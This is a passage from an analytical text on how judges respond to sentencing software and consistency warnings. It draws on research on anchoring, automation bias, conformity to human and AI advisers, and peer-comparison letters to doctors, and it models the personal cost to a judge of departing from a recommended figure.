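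Such materials can also change how people see their own role. The 2018 chapter by Saeki and Watamura mentions a book of interviews with 14 former lay judges, which includes the view that there is little point in citizens taking part if past trends decide the punishment.

### When moving towards the figure is correct

Researchers who study advice have a simple measure of how far people move:

weight of advice = (final judgment − initial judgment) / (advice − initial judgment)

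Suppose a judge first favours a sentence of 36 months, sees that the typical figure is 24, and then imposes 30. The weight of advice is (30 − 36) / (24 − 36) = 0.5, because the judge moved halfway to the typical figure. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the figure, and a weight of 1 means the judge adopted it. In the fraud case, a judge who went from 18 months to 30 after seeing 36 would have given the figure a weight of 12/18, or about 0.67.

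Collins argues that a weight well above zero is not necessarily evidence of anchoring, using an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. The experimenters told the workers that an AI model was 85% accurate and chose training examples that matched the claim. In the test, they reversed some of the model's predictions, which lowered its accuracy to 58%. Workers who followed the reversed predictions got those answers wrong, but they had good reason to trust the model.

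In a second experiment, the model was right about 60% of the time. Workers who saw its advice did worse than unaided workers when the model was wrong, and better when it was right. No one could have avoided the harm and kept the benefit without knowing in advance which predictions were wrong. Collins compares the advice to a prior, a starting belief that a person revises in light of evidence. Collins also thinks people give good advice too little weight more often than too much.

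A little algebra shows how much weight is right. Suppose that the judge's own estimate and the typical figure are both unbiased, meaning that they are correct on average, and that their errors are independent. Call the variances of those errors *V*(own) and *V*(figure). If the judge puts weight *w* on the figure, then:

final = (1 − *w*) × own + *w* × figure

expected squared error = (1 − *w*)² × *V*(own) + *w*² × *V*(figure)

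The error is smallest where its slope with respect to *w* is zero:

−2(1 − *w*) × *V*(own) + 2*w* × *V*(figure) = 0

*w* = *V*(own) / (*V*(own) + *V*(figure))

If the two estimates are equally reliable, the best weight is 0.5, and the judge who went from 36 months to 30 did the right thing. If each estimate is typically off by 6 months, moving halfway reduces the typical error of the sentence to about 4.2 months. The table gives the best weight in some other invented situations.

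| Situation | Typical error of the judge's estimate | Typical error of the figure | Best weight on the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally reliable | 6 months | 6 months | 0.5 |
| Judge new to this type of offence | 12 months | 6 months | 0.8 |
| Experienced judge with a detailed file | 3 months | 6 months | 0.2 |
| Figure is also 18 months too high because the database omits a key fact | 6 months | 19 months | 0.09 |

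The last row describes the fraud case. Its squared error is the ordinary 6² plus 18² for the missing repayment, or 360, so the best weight is 36 / (36 + 360) ≈ 0.09. A judge who knew exactly how much difference the repayment should make could correct the figure and then give it more weight. The same formula helps explain the histogram experiment. A graph with a clear peak suggests a smaller error than one without, so the students were right to give it more weight.

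Independence is a demanding assumption, because a judge who has spent years in the same system has absorbed much of the practice that the software summarises. If the two errors have a correlation of *r*, the formula becomes:

*w* = (*V*(own) − *r* × *s*(own) × *s*(figure)) / (*V*(own) + *V*(figure) − 2*r* × *s*(own) × *s*(figure))

Here *s* is the typical error, the square root of *V*. For the experienced judge in the table, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the best weight from 0.2 to (9 − 9) / (9 + 36 − 18) = 0, because the figure contains mostly what the judge already knows and adds errors of its own.

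Collins's argument is strongest when someone has checked the advice against what happened, such as whether students passed. Developers of sentencing software check its advice against past judgments, but the formula requires knowing how far the advice is from the right sentence. A judge who relies on the software's advertised accuracy may therefore follow its figure rationally and still give a worse sentence.

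A weight of 0.5 doesn't show whether the judge is biased. Varying how informative the figure is would give better evidence. If judges move as far towards a random number as towards a real typical figure, information can't be the reason. The dice experiments found some pull from a useless number, but they didn't compare it with the pull of a useful one. Bystranowski and colleagues found that relevance made a difference and called it a much-understudied topic.

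Researchers could also test whether the weight falls when a case is plainly unusual. They could show judges the same figure with two versions of the fraud file, identical except that in one the man repaid every victim before anybody reported him. Given the errors in the table, judges should give the figure a weight of about 0.5 in the ordinary version and 0.1 in the other. A weight of 0.5 in both would be anchoring in the harmful sense. Shanghai prosecutors found it difficult to depart from the 206 system's figure, even when the details might have justified it. This looks like the same kind of failure, but nobody measured how far they moved or how far they should have.

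### Why a number pulls at all

Psychologists still disagree about what causes anchoring, and the remedy depends partly on the cause. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people start from the number, adjust away from it and stop too early. On this account, a judge shown 36 months works downwards and stops at the first sentence that seems acceptable, so more time should help.

In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues ran four studies with 898 participants and could not confirm the prediction that less time draws estimates closer to the anchor. In the two studies that used a visual scale or a choice between two options, anchoring disappeared. They want to discard the present version of the theory, though they still consider adjustment the most promising idea. Rastogi and colleagues had reported that workers with 25 seconds disagreed with the AI's wrong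 predictions more often than workers with less time, but Collins notes that the result barely reached significance. Giving judges longer to think is therefore unlikely to help a court much.

Another explanation is that people assume a number is there for a reason, which is true of the figure in a consistency warning. The dice experiments show that anchoring can happen without this assumption, but it probably accounts for a good part of a genuine typical figure's influence, and being influenced for this reason is not a mistake. An honest description of the reference group and its gaps would help a judge decide how much to trust the figure.

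The theory of selective accessibility holds that comparing a case with a number brings to mind the facts that fit the number. A judge who asks whether the fraud deserves 36 months may start thinking more about the planning and the number of victims, and less about the repayment. If so, requiring the judge to list reasons why 36 might be wrong before reconsidering the draft should help. But according to Bystranowski and colleagues, studies that asked for an explicit comparison did not find larger effects than those that didn't, which counts against the theory.

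They also found evidence against the idea that the number distorts the scale, so that 18 months feels shorter after one has read 36. Limiting the possible answers should have reduced such a distortion, and it didn't. A still simpler explanation is that the number stays in mind and influences the next answer, whatever it measures. This is hard to reconcile with findings that Englich reviews, in which anchoring depends on whether the number and the judgment concern the same quantity.

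Without an agreed theory of anchoring, designers have to rely on trial and error. Warning people about anchoring is easy, but the evidence on whether it works is mixed. Englich cites an experiment in which a forewarning did not reduce the effect, while Bystranowski and colleagues mention legal studies that offer some support for warnings. Some evidence also supports making people answerable for the accuracy of their judgment. Consistency warnings, as Chinese courts use them, instead make judges answerable for differing from the typical figure, whether or not they are wrong.

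### Judging before seeing the figure

A warning should anchor a judge less than a recommendation, because it appears after the judge has worked through the case and chosen a number. The judge can weigh the typical figure against that number, and Bystranowski and colleagues found that the presence of several salient numbers seemed to limit anchoring. But they also found that a competing number from the other side in a case only slightly weakened the pull of the main one, so a warning is unlikely to be harmless.

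Saeki and Watamura's 2018 chapter reports the closest test. After a mock trial on video, in which the defendant pleaded self-defence, about half of the participants stated a sentence before they saw a graph of past sentences, and the others only afterwards. The main analysis, of up to 94 people, found a difference between the two groups. One test gave a *p*-value of 0.014, but this rose to 0.10 when the researchers restored the excluded participants, who had admitted to poor concentration or left several pages blank. Saeki and Watamura describe the result as not stable.

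With those participants included, people who had already stated a sentence changed it significantly after they saw the graph (*p* = 0.012), so committing to a number evidently doesn't stop people from changing it. Saeki and Watamura add that a request to reconsider can itself put pressure on people to change their minds. A consistency warning is such a request, but their experiment did not reproduce this pressure.

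Imhoff and Nickolaus found that the order of the two sides' demands made no difference, but their students saw both demands before choosing a sentence, so the result is little evidence about the effect of judging first. Fujita reports that psychologists who study Japanese lay judges have suggested related precautions for deliberation, such as having panel members share their views in anonymous notes and having the professional judges speak last.

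Judging first can also do harm. If it makes people cling to their drafts, they will keep bad drafts as well as good ones. For the judge in the table who is new to the offence, the best weight is 0.8, which gives a typical error of 5.4 months. If committing to a draft lowers the weight to 0.3, the error rises to 8.6 months. For the experienced judge, a fall in the weight from 0.5 to 0.2 reduces the error from 3.4 months to 2.7. Judging first is thus most valuable for people who know more about the case than the software takes into account. It is less suitable for beginners, who may do better to study past sentences before they settle on a number.

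Judges can also defeat it without meaning to. A judge who expects a warning has a reason to look up the typical figure before drafting, and Chinese courts supply the search tools. Suppose the judge in the fraud case would have given 18 months, but looks up similar cases, finds that 36 is typical, and drafts 27. The warning then arrives and the judge settles on 30. The weight of advice is (30 − 27) / (36 − 27), or about 0.33, when measured from the draft, but (30 − 18) / (36 − 18), or about 0.67, when measured from the judge's original view. Researchers who used only the drafts would detect half of the real influence and might attribute the difference to the timing of the warning.

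To prevent this, the judge would have to record a provisional sentence straight after the hearing, before any search. Wu and Lin's proposal that judges form an opinion before consulting AI would achieve this if it also covered similar-case searches. The court would also have to keep the provisional sentence from the judge's superiors and from the warning software. No procedure can stop a judge who has sentenced a hundred fraudsters from having a rough idea of the usual sentence. But the judge would have applied that idea to the man who repaid his victims, with the receipts in the file, before seeing a figure that leaves out the repayment.

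## Automation bias and conformity in experiments

The 36-month figure comes from software the court chose to install, and it reflects the decisions of many colleagues who decided differently from the judge. Either fact could influence the judge even if the number itself did not. Psychologists have mostly studied deference to machines and deference to majorities separately, usually with students or online workers, and usually with advice given before participants had made a decision.

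### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

Automation bias produces errors of commission, in which people act on a wrong prompt from an automated aid, and errors of omission, in which they miss what the aid didn't report. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) is the classic demonstration of both.

Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and gauges. They also pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the gauges and map were always accurate but the aid was not.

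Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported that students using an automated aid followed about 65% of its wrong prompts. They also missed about 41% of the events that the aid failed to announce, while students without an aid missed only 3% of the same events. A fuller account by Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, shows that the aid still did more good than harm.

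| What the aid did | Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong prompt | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Total | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The 6.0 can be calculated from the other figures in its column, since students without an aid had no wrong prompts to follow. The aid increased correct responses by 11.2 where it was right but reduced them by 2.3 where it was silent and 3.9 where it was wrong, a net gain of 5.

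How reliable does an aid have to be for this to hold? Each correct prompt added about 0.127 correct responses, and each failure by the aid cost about 0.515, averaged over the two kinds. If *e* is the share of events on which the aid fails, and people rely on it just as heavily whatever its quality, the gains and losses cancel out when:

0.127 × (1 − *e*) = 0.515 × *e*, so *e* ≈ 0.20

People would presumably rely less on a worse aid, but perhaps not much less. The aid's prompts were right 94% of the time. The students guessed about 82%, which is close to the break-even point, and they still followed most of the wrong prompts.

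Students who felt they had handed responsibility for the gauges and map to the aid made more errors of both kinds. The correlation was 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. The students answered the questions about responsibility after the flights, so some may have been rationalizing their mistakes.

The aid gave its prompt before the students responded, so the experiment resembles a recommendation more than a consistency warning. The students were also steering, and had only ten seconds before a gauge returned to normal. A judge has more time but a harder problem, because no instrument shows the right sentence, whereas the students could have caught any wrong prompt by looking at an instrument they knew to be accurate. Some laboratory experiments reversed the order, showing the aid's answer only after people had recorded their own, and found that people used the aid too little.

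Training and experience don't seem to be enough to protect people from automation bias. Aviation Today describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which professional pilots received a false message that an engine was on fire. Researchers had reminded them of five other signs of a fire, yet nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Judges who say they treat a warning only as a reference may also be sincere and still follow it.

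Skitka also tested several remedies on 144 students, who flew alone or in pairs. On average they followed 3.25 of six wrong prompts and missed 1.85 of six unannounced events. Adding a second crew member made no detectable difference, though that person also had arithmetic problems to solve. Telling students they must verify every prompt didn't help, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one. Chinese policy makes AI output only a reference for the judge, and a warning labelled that way would be much like the "Verify" prompt. The only remedy that worked was explaining the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. Students given this explanation followed 2.59 wrong prompts, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training, but missed just as many unannounced events.

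### When no warning looks like approval

That last result matters because errors of omission are harder to notice in court. A judge who receives no warning may assume the software has checked the judgment and sign it without another look, whereas with a warning the judge would at least know there was something to think about.

In most cases the assumption is partly justified. Suppose judges draft 1,000 sentences, of which 100 are wrong, and the software flags 60 of the wrong drafts and 50 of the right ones. Of the 890 drafts without a warning, 40 are wrong. That is 4.5%, compared with 10% of all the drafts, so a judge is right to be mildly reassured when no warning appears.

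In an unusual case, the absence of a warning is a sign that something has gone wrong. In the fraud case, a judge who notices the early repayment and drafts an 18-month sentence gets a warning, while one who overlooks it and drafts 36 months gets none. The second judge can't recognize the missing warning as a sign of error without first noticing that the case is unusual. Likewise, when a whole court shares a mistake, a judge who avoids it gets a warning and those who repeat it don't.

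The harm depends on how much less carefully judges read their own drafts when the software is running. Suppose that without it they would have caught 20 of those 40 errors on a final reading, and that with it they catch 10. The warnings would then have to produce ten good corrections to make up for the ten extra errors the judges miss, and those errors wouldn't appear in a log of warnings. These numbers are invented, and the flight experiment can't supply real ones, because its aid was supposed to announce every event, whereas a consistency warning was never meant to detect an overlooked receipt. We don't know whether judges keep this in mind, but researchers could test it by giving them files with a planted oversight and switching the software on for half the judges.

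A court could reduce the risk by having the software list what it compared. A note that the comparison covered the sum stolen and the confession, but not the timing of repayment, would help the judge see what still needs checking, though judges might not read it.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

Experiments on public-sector decisions have found less evidence of automation bias. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three studies from the Netherlands. In the first, 605 participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than an equivalent one from a human expert when other information cast doubt on the prediction. The second, with 904 participants, and the third, with 1,345 civil servants, also found no automation bias.

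These null results don't contradict the flight simulator result, because the two experiments made different comparisons. The flight experiment compared people who had an aid with people who had none, while the Dutch one compared advice from a machine with advice from an expert. A person who follows bad advice equally often from both sources shows no automation bias by the Dutch test, but has still followed bad advice. The null results do count against the idea that people give a prediction special authority because a computer produced it.

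The second study also tested selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about a group. Participants did this about equally with advice from algorithms and from human experts, but the civil servants in the third study didn't do it. The third study took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but officials might also differ from the public for other reasons.

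In all three studies, participants received the advice before they decided. If selective adherence also occurs when advice comes after a decision, consistency warnings could increase unequal treatment while reducing the number of departures. Suppose the software flags 100 lenient drafts for local defendants and 100 for migrants. A judge who thinks migrants are dangerous raises 60 of the migrants' sentences but only 30 of the local defendants'. Departures have fallen in both groups, but the judge has introduced a difference that wasn't in the drafts. A court would see it only if it compared the judge's responses by group.

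### One person against a majority

A judge who receives a consistency warning also learns that most colleagues would have decided otherwise. Solomon Asch ran the best-known experiments on this kind of pressure in the 1950s. A participant in a group judged which of three lines matched a fourth in length, a task so easy that people working alone hardly ever got it wrong. The others in the group were actors, who on certain trials all gave the same wrong answer aloud. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports that participants went along with them on an average of 37% of those trials.

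Participants varied widely around this average, and many never gave in. Resisting was much easier when even one other person gave the right answer. Participants heard the majority's answers before giving their own, so Asch's design, too, is closer to advice than to a warning.

Asch's results alone don't show why people conformed. Deutsch and Gerard, whose distinction between informational and normative conformity came from this line of research, tried to separate the reasons by varying whether students answered anonymously. Some students sat face to face with the group. Others sat in separate cubicles and answered by pressing a button, while lights showed what the rest of the group had supposedly chosen. Anonymous students conformed less, which suggests that some conformity was an attempt to avoid standing out. They still conformed somewhat, presumably because they took the group's agreement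 as evidence.

When Deutsch and Gerard offered a prize to the groups that made the fewest errors, students went along with a wrong majority far more often. Although the prize rewarded accuracy, it also gave each student a duty to the group. A shared statistical target might create the same sense of duty among judges in a division.

Some students also wrote down their own answer before learning what the others had chosen. They conformed much less, even when they knew nobody would ever see what they had written. Judges who write a draft before seeing a consistency warning follow the same order, so the result is encouraging for them. But the students were judging lines they could see for themselves. A judge who has drafted an 18-month sentence has much less reason to be certain, and a majority's opinion is stronger evidence when the answer is uncertain.

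### Panels of AI advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba used the same order, with machines as the majority. In their main study, 260 online workers in Japan each made 50 predictions on one of three questions: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. The workers gave a first answer, saw advice and a short explanation from each of one, three or five AI advisers, and then gave a final answer. Each adviser was right 70% of the time, and the workers' first answers were right 64% of the time.

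Three advisers helped more than one on two of the tasks. Accuracy rose from about 71% to 74% for income, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% for dating. The number of advisers made no significant difference for reoffending, and five advisers were not significantly better than one for any task. People also did not change their answers significantly more often with larger panels. Agreement among the advisers did make a difference. With three advisers, people who had first disagreed with the majority switched to its answer in 84% of income cases when the panel was unanimous and 44% when one adviser dissented. The figures were 56% and 28% for reoffending, and 63% and 35% for dating.

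Every question in the experiment had a known answer, so its results can be used to complete the table, which is impossible with court data. The table shows right and wrong first answers separately.

| Task | Panel of three | Wrong first answers that people corrected | Right first answers that people gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 90% | 79% |
| Income | Split | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 54% | 58% |
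| Reoffending | Split | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | Unanimous | 59% | 68% |
| Dating | Split | 37% | 35% |

Participants gave up right answers about as readily as wrong ones, and they gave up both more often when the panel was unanimous. They responded to how strongly the panel disagreed with them but could barely tell whether it was right. The individual percentages are imprecise because unanimous panels were seldom wrong and each participant saw few such cases, but the pattern is the same in all three tasks.

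If judges respond to warnings in this way, the benefit depends entirely on how many of the flagged drafts are wrong. Let *p* be the share that are wrong, and *s* the share of flagged drafts that judges abandon, regardless of whether they are right. Then for every flagged draft:

change in correct outcomes = *ps* − (1 − *p*)*s* = *s*(2*p* − 1)

If 60 of 100 flagged drafts are wrong, judges who abandon half of the drafts, right and wrong alike, correct 30 errors and introduce 20. If only 40 are wrong, they correct 20 errors and introduce 30. More pressure to comply increases *s*, the share of drafts abandoned, which enlarges the net gain in the first case and the net harm in the second. A court that doesn't know *p*, the share of flagged drafts that are wrong, can't tell whether the pressure is reducing its errors or adding to them.

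Following a unanimous panel more often was reasonable to some extent, because unanimous panels were right more often than split ones. But the advisers were less independent than they looked. All of them were decision trees from the same model, trained on the same 500 cases, and a language model then put their reasons into words. Participants might have given the agreement less weight if they had known this.

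In panels of five advisers, a lone dissenter reduced switching from 67% to 38% on reoffending and from 65% to 42% on dating. Showing judges a few past cases that went the other way might therefore reduce conformity, but it could also reduce accuracy. When people had first disagreed with the panel on reoffending, their final answers were right 67% of the time if the panel was unanimous and 37% if one adviser dissented. Some of them used the dissent as a reason to keep a wrong answer. With a three-to-two split, accuracy didn't improve on people's first answers in any task.

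People reported little pressure from the AI, with average ratings between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. Those who felt more pressure switched significantly more often in only one of the nine combinations of task and panel size. Nine such tests would produce at least one false positive more than a third of the time if pressure and switching were unrelated. In a smaller study with another 88 workers, Tsuchiya and Baba gave the advisers faces, names and a conversational tone, which didn't change accuracy or average switching.

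This experiment is one of the closest to a consistency warning because of its timing, but its participants got advice on every question, including the many on which the advisers agreed with them. They also earned a flat fee of $5.50 for about 50 minutes and were accountable to no one, so the advice influenced them mostly as apparent evidence.

### Moral dilemmas and private answers

Sentencing involves moral judgment as well as prediction, and people might hold a moral view more firmly than a guess about someone's income. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, tested this by giving 165 people in Russia 18 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. On 12 of them, the advice was meant to contradict the answer people there usually give.

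One group answered on a video call after several actors had given identical answers. A second group heard recordings in a synthetic voice, presented as the answers of an AI system. A third heard the same kind of voice give answers with a sentence or two of moral reasoning, for example about minimising harm. A control group answered without any influence. Each experimental group had 41 or 42 people.

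The AI without reasons influenced people significantly less than the actors or the AI with reasons did. Venerina and colleagues describe the influence of the actors and the AI with reasons as equivalent, but the lack of a significant difference between them doesn't establish that. On the study's index of conformity, these two groups differed by 0.106 with a standard error of 0.150, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.19 to 0.40. That interval includes 0.31, the gap between the AI with reasons and the AI without, so the actors could have been more influential than the AI with reasons by that much.

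The index is also hard to interpret. It measures how far answers were from a baseline taken from the control group. Answers closer to the baseline count as more conforming, even though the planted answers were supposed to oppose the control group's. The comparison of the three groups leaves out the control group, so it ranks the influences but doesn't show how far any of them moved people from their own view.

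After speaking, each participant entered an answer on a private form. Spoken and private answers differed 56% of the time in the group with actors, compared with 2.6% when an AI gave reasons and 0.8% when it gave none. Participants in the group with actors seem to have said one thing to the other callers and believed another, as Deutsch and Gerard's distinction would predict. Those who heard the AI had little reason to hide what they thought, and one of them asked in an interview, "what is AI going to do to me?"

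The paper doesn't specify whether the index used the spoken or the private answers, which matters a great deal because the gap between them is so large. If it used the spoken answers, much of the apparent equivalence would come from treating people who were being polite the same as people who had changed their minds.

The participants received the advice before they answered, so the study did not test warnings, but it suggests that such a test should record both public and private answers. The sentence in a court's database is the judge's public answer. A confidential question about what the judge would have imposed if nobody had been watching would supply the private one. The study also gives some reason to expect a warning with an explanation to be more persuasive than a bare figure. Greater persuasiveness would be an improvement only if the explanation helped judges distinguish good warnings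 from bad ones. The online workers in Tsuchiya and Baba's study had explanations from every adviser and still gave up right answers nearly as often as wrong ones.

### Letters to doctors who prescribe more than their peers

Unlike these experiments, a large trial in American medicine involved real decisions, and its notice came after they had been made. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled people, identified roughly the 5% of primary care doctors who prescribed the most quetiapine. Quetiapine is an antipsychotic that doctors often give to patients with dementia to control agitation, a use that regulators haven't approved and that studies have linked to falls, strokes and death.

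*Effect of Peer Comparison Letters for High-Volume Primary Care Prescribers of Quetiapine* (Sacarny et al., 2018) reports an experiment in which Medicare randomly assigned 5,055 doctors to two groups. In 2015, Medicare sent 2,527 of them three letters stating that their quetiapine prescribing was high relative to their peers and under review. The other 2,528 got a letter about an unrelated regulation. The warned doctors prescribed about 11% fewer days of quetiapine than the others over nine months and about 16% fewer over two years.

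Sacarny and colleagues found that patients with a doubtful reason for taking quetiapine received about 6% less of it, while those whose diagnosis justified it received about 2% less. The doctors were thus better than the online workers at telling unjustified departures from justified ones, but they still cut back for some patients whom guidelines would have let them treat.

Harnisch, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Physician Antipsychotic Overprescribing Letters and Cognitive, Behavioral, and Physical Health Outcomes*, followed the doctors' patients with dementia until the end of 2018, including 84,881 in nursing homes and 261,288 living in the community. Use of the drug fell by 6.7% in nursing homes, mostly in the first 18 months, and by 14.8% in the community, where the effect lasted throughout the nearly four-year period. Doctors didn't detectably switch patients to other antipsychotics.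 Harnisch and colleagues found no significant worsening in thinking, agitation, depression or hospital stays, and slightly fewer deaths in the community.

This is much better evidence than courts have, because patients' health provides a standard from outside the reference group. But it is weaker proof of safety than the sample size suggests. In nursing homes, the letters reduced the share of patients taking any quetiapine by only 0.6 percentage points. If every one of those patients had become agitated as a result, the overall rate of agitation would have risen by 0.6 points, which is within the study's confidence interval of a 1.2-point fall to a 0.8-point rise. The average across all patients therefore can't rule out serious harm to the few whose treatment changed.

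The fall in deaths has a similar problem. The death rate in the community was 0.1 points lower per quarter, while the share of patients taking the drug was 1.6 points lower. If stopping the drug explained the whole difference in deaths, it would have prevented about one death per quarter for every 16 patients who stopped, or about 6%. That is more than the group's overall death rate of about 4%, so chance probably accounts for some of the difference. Harnisch and colleagues treated the result as exploratory and tested many other outcomes.

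Unlike the warning in the fraud case, the trial's letters concerned a doctor's whole pattern of prescribing, as Wu Yuhao's scores did for Beijing judges. They left the doctor to decide which patients could do without the drug. A doctor who knew that one patient had good reason to take it could keep that prescription and cut others. A judge warned about an 18-month draft sentence has no such choice, because the software has already picked the case. Medicare also had medical grounds for thinking the highest prescribers were prescribing too much, whereas a sentence's distance from the average is often the only evidence against it.

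The letters combined a comparison with peers and a statement that Medicare was reviewing the doctor, and no group in the trial received only one of the two. An earlier set of Medicare letters, about controlled substances, had no detectable effect on doctors. Harnisch and colleagues think the stronger language of the quetiapine letters may explain why they worked. If so, the doctors were responding at least partly to the prospect of answering to Medicare.

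## When departing from the norm carries a personal cost

Like a doctor who expects to answer to Medicare, the judge in the fraud case could still believe that 18 months is right but be unwilling to face the consequences of imposing it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models how such consequences change decisions and how their effect differs from that of new information.

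### A penalty for mistakes made against advice

In the model, a person chooses between a risky option and a safe one. The main example is bail. Releasing a defendant before trial is risky because the defendant may commit a crime or fail to return to court. Detention is safe only in the sense that it prevents this. Either choice can be a mistake, with a cost of c_I for detaining someone who would have behaved well and c_II for releasing someone who then does harm.

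If the judge puts the probability of harm at *p*, release has an expected cost of *p* × c_II and detention one of (1 − *p*) × c_I. The judge releases the defendant as long as:

*p* × c_II ≤ (1 − *p*) × c_I, which means *p* ≤ c_I / (c_I + c_II)

With both costs at 1, the limit is 0.5.

Now suppose that software recommends detention. A judge who releases the defendant anyway, and turns out to be wrong, pays an extra penalty, Δ. Perhaps a newspaper asks why the judge ignored the software. The cost of a harmful release is now c_II + Δ, so the limit becomes:

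*p* ≤ c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ)

With a penalty of Δ = 2, the level of risk above which the judge detains falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Without the penalty, a judge who puts the risk at 40% would release the defendant, because the expected loss is 0.4 from release and 0.6 from detention. With the penalty, the judge's expected loss from release rises to 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the judge detains.

The recommendation may also have given the judge information. Suppose the judge first put the risk at 30% and raised it to 40% after seeing the recommendation. This information alone wouldn't change the decision, because 40% is still below the 50% threshold. If we keep the estimate at 40% and add the penalty, the decision does change, and the judge detains someone despite thinking it would be better to release them.

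The penalty applies only if the departure turns out badly, so it doesn't deter a judge who is certain. It matters most in difficult cases, where any choice could easily be wrong. As Δ grows, the judge departs from the recommendation only when sure of being right.

McLaughlin and Spiess also allow for a penalty for being needlessly cautious when the recommendation was to take the risk, but they expect it to be smaller in many settings. Nobody sees how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, or how well a rejected job applicant would have worked. In the fraud case, the 18-month sentence is the risky choice. If the man commits another fraud soon after his release, people will ask about the warning, but if he serves 36 months when he deserved 18, nothing may draw attention to the mistake.

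Institutions can create the penalty through audits, malpractice suits or performance reviews. It could also arise in the judge's own mind, in which case a court can't remove it by cancelling an audit. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and they may count losses relative to the recommended option. If harm from ignoring the advice weighs three times as heavily as the same harm otherwise would, the effect is the same as Δ = 2.

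Advice can still help despite the penalty. In one of McLaughlin and Spiess's examples, the judge and the software each have half of the evidence, a random number between 0 and 1. Release leads to harm whenever the two numbers add up to at least 1, and the software recommends detention when its own number is above 0.5. If a harmful release and an unnecessary detention each count as a loss of 1, a judge without advice gets 25% of cases wrong. Recommendations cut this to 12.5% without a penalty, and to 14.1% with a penalty of 2 for harmful releases against advice. If the penalties in both directions are enormous, the judge always follows the recommendation and the error rate returns to 25%, because the judge's own number no longer affects the decision. McLaughlin and Spiess also prove that in some other settings any recommendation would make decisions worse than no recommendation.

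### The cost of writing reasons

Some Chinese courts require judges to explain departures. This duty works differently from Δ because the judge has to write the explanation even if the departure is right. McLaughlin and Spiess don't include such a duty in their model. It is easy to add, but the results that follow are an extension and not theirs.

Let *k* be the cost to the judge of every departure. Release against a recommendation to detain now costs *p* × c_II + *k*, while detention still costs (1 − *p*) × c_I, so the limit is:

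*p* ≤ (c_I − *k*) / (c_I + c_II)

With both costs at 1 and *k* = 0.2, the limit is 0.4. The judge who puts the risk at 40% can just about justify the extra work and releases the defendant, but a colleague who puts it at 45% does not release the defendant.

The colleague's decision does little damage, because at 45% detention has an expected cost of 0.55 and release one of 0.45, a difference of only 0.10. A judge drops a departure only if its expected benefit is smaller than *k*. Under a modest writing duty, judges therefore drop only the departures they consider barely worthwhile, whereas a penalty of Δ = 2 can make them give up benefits of up to 0.5.

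This defence of written reasons depends on *k* being small compared with what is at stake. If *k* is larger than c_I, no judge will depart, however certain. Having to write a page of explanation may not deter a judge when ten years of prison are at stake, but it may when the difference is a few extra weeks. The duty is therefore likely to produce the most conformity in minor cases, which are also the most common. It will affect overworked judges more than others.

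*k* is the effort of departing from the norm minus the effort of complying with it. In the courts Luo studied, judges have to justify only unusual sentences. If a court required equally full reasons for every sentence, *k* would be close to zero, and the court would still have reasons for the unusual ones.

The strongest argument for requiring written reasons is that many judges estimate risk poorly, whereas the argument so far assumes they estimate it well. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the American bail judges they studied did worse than a risk algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, report that the better judges in a sample of 62 were less likely to release defendants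 when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although this does little to predict whether a defendant will misbehave. A judge who had to write "lives out of state" would give the court a reason it could check against its own records.

Recorded reasons could also expose unequal treatment. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the economist Alex Albright, which found that Kentucky judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. It also cites the opposite result from child welfare in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff using their own judgment reduced the gap between Black and white children to 9%, from 20% under the algorithm alone. Without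 recorded reasons, a court would find it hard to know whether its judges' overrides are widening or narrowing racial gaps.

Having to explain a decision doesn't always improve it. That may depend on whether the person asking wants a good decision or a particular one. Elections can create pressure for a particular decision. According to Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, bail judges facing a competitive partisan election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and rates of pretrial misconduct barely changed. The overall misconduct rate may have stayed flat partly because high-risk defendants are a small group, but the result gives no sign that scrutiny made the judges better at deciding whom to detain. Voters notice when a released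 defendant commits a crime, so their scrutiny probably made only that kind of mistake riskier for judges.

A head of division who reads an explanation next to the figure of 36 months also sees the system's answer. A court could reduce this pressure by giving the explanation to a reader who doesn't know the typical outcome and asking only whether the reasons support the sentence.

### Kentucky's bail recommendations

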